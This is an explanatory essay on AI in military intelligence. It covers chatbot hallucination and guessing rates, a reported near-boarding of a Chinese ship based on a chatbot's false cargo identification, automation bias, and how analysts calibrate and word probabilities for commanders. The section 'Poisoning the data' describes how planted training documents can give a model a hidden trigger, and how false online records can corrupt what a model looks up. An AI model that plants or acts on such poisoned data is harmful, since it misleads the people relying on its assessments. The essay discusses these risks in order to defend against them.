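Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models hallucinate partly because of how people grade them. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing, as a student does in a multiple-choice exam. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and "I don't know" earned nothing, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75 percent.

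Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures, among those a model does not answer correctly, how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

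Someone reading a model's answers needs a slightly different figure, the share of those answers that are false. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, so a general ranking by knowledge would place them level. If one guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 28 percent of its answers are false. If the other guesses wrongly on only 4 percent of the rest, about 3 percent of its answers are false.

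The choice of model is becoming a practical matter for intelligence staff. The Pentagon has agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies to put their technology on its classified networks. One stated purpose is to "streamline data synthesis", according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to that intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

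Ynet gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials looked harder at the report only shortly before the planned boarding. They found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped.

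The first failure was the chatbot's identification of the ship's cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot invented a component or misread an ordinary item that also has nuclear uses.

The analyst apparently passed on the chatbot's answer without checking it, although ships so rarely carry parts for nuclear weapons that a false alarm was more likely. If 1 in 10,000 Chinese cargo ships in the region carries such parts, and the chatbot would flag 90 percent of those ships and 1 in 1,000 of the others, a flagged ship has only about an 8 percent chance of carrying them.

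Putting the chatbot's answer in the standard report format then removed the reader's best reason to doubt it. In that format, a reply that would otherwise have looked unchecked seemed to be the work of an analyst who had already checked it. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

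The last failure was that the checking seems to have started only when the boarding was close. Preparing to board while someone checked the report would have been sensible, since aircraft can turn round. According to Perfil, the check succeeded because officials could still go back to the original data.

The whole account rests on four anonymous people, and not all of them vouched for every detail. Perfil reports that two described armed personnel preparing to board, while others confirmed that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions either. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked inspectors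 general to investigate, but their letter cited the press and contained no evidence beyond that, according to *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (Gulf News). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which collected Chinese scholars' reactions for China's state-run *Global Times*, also relied on CNN. No official confirmation or denial appears to have followed.

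One of the four sources claimed that the report "almost started a war," but there is some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces shadowed it for weeks. China eventually accepted an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. People made that mistake without a chatbot, but "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," as one source told CNN. The *Yinhe* dispute unfolded slowly enough for the two governments to negotiate, and a boarding party would have left much less time.

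### The school in Minab

At the start of the American campaign against Iran in February 2026, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, most of them children, according to Arab News. The strike seems to have relied on real but outdated information. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school.

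Better information existed elsewhere in the system. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that the military missed a note that the site was a school. CNN had also reported that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to the Azerbaijani agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). These would be different failures, because software that connects records could have put the note next to the coordinates, but it can't do much about a warning that someone has read and set aside.

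A high confidence score does not protect against outdated records. A program that assesses a building from its file can be right about the building as it was when the file was made, and the score will not fall just because the file is old. An officer therefore needs to see the date of each record next to the score.

The pace of the campaign is an obvious possible cause, but Central Command had reviewed its targets before the war, when there was more time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Checking targets at that rate would have taken 42 people working without a break, if each target took one person an hour. According to The Decoder, an optional step called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that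 skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable.

As of September 2026, the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike, Arab News reports. *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* (CBS News) cites two sources who said that American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon did not say how. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. But the senators' letter mentions public reports of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data. Both accounts could be right, because if a targeting system passed on an outdated record, someone had still failed to update it and someone else had approved the target.

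### What success at forecasting proves

Failures like these make the news, while correct assessments usually don't. On public forecasting questions, where successes are counted too, AI now does about as well as professional forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means giving the eventual outcome about 22 percent more probability, for example 61 percent instead of 50, and a 0.26-point lead means giving it about a quarter of one percent more.

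Some of this skill would carry over to intelligence work. If someone had asked a good forecasting bot how often accusations about a ship's cargo prove true, it might well have given a number low enough to prompt a check of the manifest.

But a forecasting question already specifies what counts as a "yes" and when to check, whereas an analyst with a cargo manifest first has to work out what to ask. Forecasting bots can also draw on public news, where many people have discussed whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. Hardly any public writing bears on the contents of one container, and a secret report about it may come from a single source that nobody can cross-check.

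Deception is a bigger difference. Hardly anyone plants false evidence to fool the bots on Metaculus, though somebody may try as more people rely on them. Smugglers write manifests to hide what they carry, and a rival might forge one to incriminate a shipper. A bot with an excellent record on evidence that nobody had falsified could fail on documents like these for the same reason the detector missed the Marines.

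Developers of forecasting bots also learn within months which forecasts were wrong, while an intelligence agency may wait decades or never find out. The agency could still test models on sealed files from old cases, including some in which the adversary lied, and score the answers. Famous cases would not work because their outcomes are already in the models' training data.

### People who check machines

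Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, reduces the number of errors a person catches when reviewing a machine's answer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system.

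People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also mattered. The participants were ordinary members of the public with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may be different in a trained crew. Still, the pattern fits what veteran intelligence officials told CNN, that younger analysts who have grown used to AI tools may trust them without enough scrutiny. It also suggests that a short introductory course could make matters worse by turning distrust of the machine into too much trust.

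Researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that chatbot users spent less and less time checking answers and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". In one of their experiments, a chatbot raised people's accuracy on reasoning puzzles by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong.

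On those figures, if all mistakes are equally bad, people do better with the chatbot than without it when it is right more than three times in eight. But if a mistake the chatbot causes is 100 times as bad as one it prevents, it has to be right more than 98 percent of the time.

A Princeton paper from February 2026 found that the default behaviour of a popular chatbot affects people much as seeing only evidence that supports their beliefs does, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". This is especially dangerous for an analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a chatbot for a second opinion.

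### Poisoning the data

An adversary can also cause errors deliberately through data poisoning, which means planting false material in the data that a system learns from or consults. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that a decision-support system becomes more useful but also more exposed as it takes in more data. Armed forces have good reason to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public sources, but an adversary can add false material to some of those sources.

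Poisoned training data changes the system itself. An adversary might add a few hundred pictures of drones with a white stripe on the wing, each labeled "bird", to a drone detector's training data. The detector may then pass every ordinary test and still take any striped drone for a bird. Its calibration against test outcomes would look excellent unless the tests included striped drones.

An adversary may need to plant relatively few documents in a language model's training data to corrupt it. Anthropic's *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About the same number worked on a small model and on one some 20 times larger. Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and the study did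 not test whether so few documents could produce a believable false assessment.

Poisoning what a system looks up is simpler, because the adversary only has to publish false documents and wait for the system to find them. Arab News reports that media investigations found Israel had funded campaigns to shape chatbots' answers about Gaza, partly through fake think tanks that published AI-generated papers with no real authors. An adversary could use the same method to put a few false port records online, which a chatbot might then combine with genuine intercepts. Nothing suggests that anyone did this in the case of the Chinese ship, but the commanders would have received much the same report if someone had.

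Homeland Security Newswire also warns that poisoned data can do more harm than the attacker intended. A state that corrupts an enemy's maps to protect a radar station might divert an incoming missile into an apartment block. The enemy would then have killed civilians by accident, and the state that altered the maps might retaliate.

### Checks that would help

The senators' letter calls for standards that keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence. No standard can do that, and reports written by people contain errors too. A more realistic aim is to find the errors before anyone acts on them.

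The most useful check is to trace each claim to its source. A report on the ship would have had to cite the line in the manifest and, separately, the evidence that the item on that line was a nuclear component. A person has to open both sources, because a language model can cite a real document that does not support the claim. This takes time, so it makes sense to start with the claims the action depends on, which here was a single identification. Human writing needs the same check. Homeland Security Newswire describes the ship as suspected of carrying nuclear components to Iran, but AFP's account in The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify the destination. Iran is a natural guess and may be right, but an officer who took it for a reported fact would see a much more urgent threat.

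Machine-written text needs a permanent label, as exercise data does, and the label should record what the machine did. The reader has little to worry about if the chatbot only tidied the layout, but if it identified the cargo, the whole assessment depends on that identification. A general label such as "AI-assisted" will soon appear on nearly every report, and people will stop noticing it.

Several reports that repeat one chatbot's answer should count as one piece of evidence, like the screens at NORAD. The ship story is an example, since its many online versions all go back to CNN's four sources. A second chatbot can usefully check the first if it gets the raw manifest rather than the first one's answer, although models with similar training may make the same mistake.

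The system must also be able to return "unknown", as the malware classifier built by Williams and colleagues did for most samples from groups it had never seen. Its users have to accept that answer, because a commander who always demands a best guess will get one from the analyst or the software. In the case of the ship, an assessment of "cargo unknown, possible nuclear use" would have been reason enough to have someone read the manifest while the aircraft were still on the ground.

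## How well people estimate, and how they tell commanders

A commander can't tell from one best guess whether the officer who gave it is good at guessing. If the officer puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent and no attack comes, the officer may have judged badly, or this may have been one of the three times in ten when nothing happens. To tell the difference, the commander needs many of the officer's judgements, each with a stated probability and a known outcome.

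Suppose a base receives ten reports of hostile drones, and four turn out to be correct. One analyst gives every report a 40 percent chance of being correct. Her calibration is perfect, but she hasn't helped the commander decide which reports to believe. A second analyst gives 90 percent to five reports, of which four are correct, and 10 percent to the other five, which are all wrong. His calibration is slightly off, but his Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.09 and hers is 0.24. A good score requires both telling true reports from false ones and attaching the right amount of certainty to each, and some people do the first well but the second badly.

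### Officials who were too sure

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has assembled the largest public collection of such judgements by national security officials. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending courses at four military colleges in North America and Europe. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Together they made 63,130 assessments.

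Of the statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true, 57 percent were true, as were 32 percent of those they gave a 10 percent chance. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything. The answers of 90 percent did much of the damage. With 57 percent of those statements true, they score:

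0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.35

Friedman calculated that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. A commander would still learn more from them than from someone who always said 50 percent, because statements they judged likely were true much more often than statements they judged unlikely. But the commander would need to know to interpret their "90 percent" as 57 percent.

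The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were judging. Friedman tested this with 280 questions, each written in two opposite versions. Half the participants might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average estimates for the two versions should add up to about 100 percent, but they added up to 110. An officer who is asked "Is this an attack?" may therefore give a higher probability of attack than one who is asked "Is this harmless?" and subtracts the answer from 100.

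Listing the possible explanations and making their probabilities add up to 100 percent helps to prevent this. Friedman's example is the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing before the 2003 war. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. An analyst who has to divide 100 percent between centrifuges, rockets and other uses can't raise the probability of centrifuges without lowering the probability of another use.

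Some of the overconfidence was easy to reduce. Friedman had a random group of participants spend about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it, and nearly all of the improvement came from being less certain. Their score was still worse than 0.25. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month.

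The survey measured quick answers rather than finished intelligence. Participants were told not to look anything up, and they had less reason to think hard than they would if lives were at stake. Their overconfidence may also partly reflect the choice of questions, since people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. But Friedman found much the same bias in almost every subset of his questions, and it was somewhat worse for forecasts than for facts.

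### Analysts who were not sure enough

A Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), found the opposite bias in finished intelligence. Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa over nearly seven years. A typical forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts had given each forecast a number for internal use, which they left out of the finished report.

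The forecasts were extremely accurate. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while always stating the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. In 94 percent of cases they were on the right side of 50 percent. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greatest on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the forecasts further from 50 percent, for example by treating 75 percent as 90 percent, reduced the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5.

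The same correction would have made the estimates of the officials in Friedman's survey even worse. He advises his readers to do the reverse and treat something they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90. A commander who doesn't know whether an estimator is overconfident or underconfident therefore doesn't know which way to adjust the number. The Canadian correction also turned 90 percent into 100, which would be unwise in a threat assessment because no later evidence could lower the probability.

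One explanation for the difference is the work that goes into a report. The Canadian analysts were specialists who consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast. They could also expect sceptical readers to hold them to account. Friedman suggests that an organisation that works this way may curb its staff's natural overconfidence and even overcorrect for it.

But review doesn't always do this. He cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which are among the most carefully coordinated American reports. The early judgements were quite overconfident, though later ones were better. Another study, by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

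The choice of questions probably matters too. Friedman's participants had to answer the survey's questions, while the Canadian analysts mostly chose what to forecast within their own specialities. Mandel and Barnes also left about a fifth of the numbered forecasts out of their main results because the outcomes were ambiguous. Including them with rough scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), again found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts, and did not find that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

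No study seems to have asked the same people the same questions twice, once for a quick answer and once for a full report, which would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. Until one does, it seems safest to treat a judgement made in a few minutes at an air-defence post as more like Friedman's survey answers, and a report that took a week as more like the Canadian forecasts. This is a concern for decisions to strike, because an officer who is 90 percent sure may have had only minutes to reach that judgement.

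### Words for probabilities

Even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead if the reader takes the words differently from the writer. In 1961, American military planners thought a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success. In their written report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. After the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed, the report's author explained that he had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good".

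Intelligence services now publish scales that define the words they use for probability. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issues for all US intelligence agencies. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

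| American terms | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
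| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The scales mostly agree, but an American analyst would call an attack with a 42 percent chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". Two allied commanders who read these assessments might prepare for the same threat quite differently. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 8 percent has to round it up or down.

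Neither scale is much use for rare disasters. A "remote" chance of attack could mean 1 in 20, and on the British scale it could also mean 1 in 10,000. At the guarded site described earlier, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 after one alarm, and falls to 1 in 10,000 if a second sensor stays silent. A British report would call both chances "remote".

Readers may also ignore the scale. In older experiments collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), people on average took "likely" to mean about 72 percent. In one of those studies, the middle half of readers put it between 55 and 85 percent, so roughly a quarter put it above 85, above both official ranges. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review of 20 studies that found broad agreement about most probability words but not about "possible".

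According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), experiments have found that people take a word like "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is common or has severe consequences. In a warning about a nuclear attack, the event's rarity would lower the probability a reader infers, while its severity would raise it, so the writer can't easily predict how someone will read "unlikely".

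Language models add another source of error when they summarise reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier research that found models assign roughly the same probabilities to words such as "likely" as people do, but that a model's beliefs about the subject distort its reading much more than people's beliefs distort theirs. If an analyst writes that an attack is "likely" and the model assigns it a low probability, the summary may be weaker than the original. Putting a numerical probability next to the word would help prevent this.

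### Probability and confidence

Suppose two analysts each think there is a 50 percent chance that an intruder in a power company's network is preparing an attack. One has studied the intruder for six months, and the other heard about it an hour ago. The second analyst's estimate is much more likely to change by tomorrow. Intelligence services use "confidence" to describe this difference.

The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low according to the information available, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The American directive bases confidence on the evidence and logic behind a judgement and on how well the analyst understands the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. This makes sense because a reader could take "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely"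 to mean that the attack is only moderately likely.

The distinction has still caused trouble. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, published a paper calling for confidence levels to be refined or replaced. The paper noted that agencies define the levels differently and that most reports seem to use "moderate" by default. It also gave an example of two statements that make no sense together: Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, and we have low confidence in this judgement. It is hard to see how an analyst with such poor evidence could be almost certain.

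### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of what advisers told Obama. The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the chance that he was there as high as 95 percent. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 percent. Most of the others said about 80 percent, and the lowest estimates were 40 or even 30 percent. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

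If the four estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally credible, it is sensible to average them, which gives 69 percent. But they probably weren't equally credible. The 40 came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it should have counted for less. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent. However, the team leader who gave the 95 may have been too attached to his or her own case, which is a reason to give that figure less weight too.

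Settling on 50 percent, as Obama seems to have done, gives the low estimates too much weight. People often move towards 50 percent when the experts disagree. They also adjust probabilities to be on the safe side, lowering them for a raid and raising them for a warning of an attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake because caution belongs in the decision, where the consequences of being wrong are weighed. A commander who receives an already cautious estimate and then decides cautiously counts the same caution twice.

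Averaging works only when everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said that everyone had in this case, and that they disagreed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, so he distrusted partial evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example where averaging fails. Two analysts both start out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that it is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and says 40 percent. The average is 35, but neither has seen the other's evidence. If the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule combines them like two independent sensors:

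(1/19) × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4

The first number is the prior odds, and the other two are the likelihood ratios that would move the analysts from 5 percent to 30 and 40 percent. Odds of 5.4 to 1 are a probability of about 84 percent, far above either estimate. Multiplying the bin Laden estimates like this would be just as wrong, because the advisers were all judging the same evidence. Before combining a set of estimates, a commander needs to ask what evidence each person has seen.

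*The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes this account of Obama's thinking. It argues that he meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the odds were 50/50. That may well be right, but he still had to judge whether bin Laden's presence was likely enough to justify the risk. An estimate of 69 or 78 percent would have been more useful for that than a list of conflicting figures.

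Because bin Laden was there, the team leader's estimate of 95 percent has the best Brier score of the group. That score is weak evidence of who judged best, because if the true chance had been 60 percent, he would also have been there more often than not.

### How much the estimate could change

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that when analysts state their confidence in an estimate, they should tell the decision-maker how far it might move, and how soon. Suppose analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent. If they have exhausted their sources, another month of study might move the estimate only to 60 or 80 percent. But if they expect new information, there might be a 35 percent chance of learning that he is definitely there, a 15 percent chance of learning that he isn't, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. Waiting is worth much more in the second case,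 unless he is likely to notice that someone is watching him.

In both cases, the possible future estimates average 70 percent when weighted by how likely each one is. They have to, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should raise it now.

This would be useful to the guard whose camera and phone call left an 8 percent chance of an attack and an 83 percent chance of a hobby drone. Suppose a patrol would find the hobbyist in 60 percent of hobby-drone cases. The patrol then has about a 50 percent chance of finding one, and if it does, the chance of an attack falls to almost nothing. If it finds nobody, the chance of an attack rises to about 17 percent. Both 8 and 17 percent are "very unlikely" on the American scale, so a commander reading a report that used only words would not see that the danger had doubled.

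### Do numbers make people rash?

Many intelligence officers dislike giving numbers. The UK government says it uses words because a figure such as 55 percent could look too precise for judgements that rarely rest on quantitative data. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages in its reports. A decision-maker might assume that a precise figure is backed by solid evidence, and act when a vaguer estimate would have prompted more questions.

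*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 other people. The experiments tested whether seeing probabilities as numbers made people more willing to support a risky action and less willing to gather information first. People who saw numbers were instead less willing to support risky actions and more interested in getting further information.

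One plausible reason is that a number makes the chance of failure harder to ignore. Someone who reads that a raid will "probably" succeed may not think much about what happens if it fails, but a 65 percent chance of success also means a 35 percent chance of failure. Friedman and colleagues mention General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 request for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan, which he said offered "the best prospect for success". That prospect might still have been poor, and without some idea of how likely success was, Obama couldn't judge whether it justified sending the troops.

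These results are reassuring but limited. People answering a survey don't face the consequences of their answers, and the experiments tested probabilities from human analysts, not a score on a weapons operator's screen.

The sceptics were partly right about the people who produce the numbers. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Friedman's later survey found less of a difference between numbers and words. Officials who used words were clearly overconfident too, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. Using words instead of numbers would not have protected readers from overconfident estimates, and would have made the mistakes harder to measure.

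A better remedy is to keep the numbers and show people their scores. Friedman says it took about 20 minutes per group to give his survey, process the answers and return individual results. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. Without those records, a commander can't know whether an agency's "90 percent" judgments have come true 57 percent of the time or nearly always.

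## How probable is probable enough to act

A 10 percent chance of attack is more than enough to justify locking a gate but far too low to justify shooting down an aircraft. Whether a probability is high enough depends on how much harm the action would do if there is no attack and how much it would prevent if there is one.

### The threshold

Suppose an aircraft the size of a small private plane is heading for a base at night and nobody can identify it. Let p be the probability that it is an attack drone. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, here shooting down a private plane, and M the loss from ignoring a real attack. If the commander shoots, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If the commander holds fire, it is p × M. Shooting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

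p > F / (F + M)

If shooting down a private plane (F = 30) would be three times as bad as letting a drone through (M = 10), the decision threshold is F/(F + M) = 30/40, or 75 percent.

M includes only the losses that acting would prevent. If the drone will wreck a radar whatever the commander does, the radar doesn't count toward M. This makes M especially hard to estimate for a reprisal, which can prevent losses only by discouraging later attacks.

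Whether a stated probability justifies shooting depends on the record of the person who gives it. Suppose an officer tells the commander that the chance of an attack is 90 percent. If that estimate is accurate, it is above the threshold for shooting, because holding fire has an expected loss of 9 and shooting has an expected loss of 3. But when the officials in Friedman's survey said 90 percent, they were right 57 percent of the time. If this officer is like them, holding fire has an expected loss of 5.7 and shooting 12.9, so the commander should hold fire. If the officer is more like the Canadian analysts, who tended to be underconfident, shooting is the better choice.

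The rule is to act when the posterior odds exceed F / M, here 3 to 1. Dividing this threshold by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed. The evidence must be about 300 times as likely in an attack as otherwise if the base rate is 1 in 100, and about 300,000 times as likely if it is 1 in 100,000.

### What another check is worth

The commander can often find out more before deciding. Suppose a fighter pilot can fly alongside the aircraft, and will identify it correctly 90 percent of the time whether it is hostile or harmless. If the true probability of an attack is 57 percent, the possible results are:

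| Pilot's report | Aircraft is hostile | Aircraft is harmless | Chance it is hostile, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 51.3% | 4.3% | 92% |
| Harmless | 5.7% | 38.7% | 13% |

The commander should shoot if the pilot reports a hostile aircraft and hold fire otherwise. Under this rule, the chance of letting an attack through is 5.7 percent, at a loss of 10, and the chance of shooting down a private plane is 4.3 percent, at a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.57 + 1.29 = 1.86.

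Without the check, the best choice was to hold fire, with an expected loss of 5.7. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 3.84, and it is worth making if the delay, the fuel and the danger to the pilot together add less than that to the loss.

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the chance of an attack is below 25 percent before the check, a report that the aircraft is hostile won't raise it above the 75 percent threshold for acting. If the chance is already above about 96 percent, a report that the aircraft is harmless won't bring it below that threshold.

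Overconfidence makes checks look less valuable than they are. A commander who believes the officer's estimate of 90 percent expects to lose 3 by shooting at once and 1.2 by checking first, so the check seems to save only 1.8. This commander would refuse a check that added a loss of 2. That would be a bad mistake if the true figure is 57 percent, because shooting at once then loses 12.9 on average and the check saves about 11.

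Waiting may be better even when the probability really is above the threshold. At 80 percent, shooting at once has an expected loss of 6, and checking first would cut that to 1.4 if the delay did no harm. If the delay lets a real attacker do some damage, checking is still better unless that damage is more than 6.4 of the 10 units that shooting at once would have saved. Waiting can itself be a check, as it probably would have been for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

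### Responses that can be undone

Shooting is rarely the only option. The table gives invented losses for four responses to the unidentified aircraft, in the same units as before.

| Response | Loss if it is a false alarm (F) | Loss prevented if the attack is real (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send people to shelters | 0.02 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Jam the aircraft's control link | 0.5 | 8 | 6% |
| Shoot it down | 30 | 10 | 75% |
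| Strike the country thought to have sent it | 200 | 10 | 95% |

The first two thresholds are low because people can leave a shelter and an operator can switch off a jammer. At the guarded site described earlier, a single alarm meant a 1 percent chance of attack, which would justify taking shelter. The camera and the phone call raised the chance to 8 percent, which would justify jamming.

A mild option also raises the threshold for a drastic one. Once the commander can jam the aircraft, shooting it down prevents only 2 more units of loss than jamming if the attack is real, and causes 29.5 more if it isn't. Shooting is then better only if the probability of an attack is above 29.5/31.5, or about 94 percent, instead of 75 percent. A base that buys a jammer should therefore respond to more alarms but shoot at fewer aircraft.

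Some responses are harder to reverse than they look. A power company that disconnects a control system on a false alarm may cause a blackout, and an intruder who knows this could set off the alarm on purpose. Defensive measures can also frighten the other side, as NATO's protective suits might have done during Able Archer 83.

### Losses that are hard to price

The formula needs F and M in the same units, but there is no agreed way to compare a destroyed radar with a planeload of passengers. One way around this is to consider what a threshold implies. A commander who shoots at 75 percent accepts one mistaken shootdown for every three correct ones. Someone who finds that ratio appalling has a higher threshold, and can say so without assigning a value to a life. Trying a range of values also helps. If M is 10 and F is anywhere from 10 to 100, the threshold is between 50 and 91 percent, so the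 commander can shoot at 95 percent and hold fire at 40 without settling on an exact value for F.

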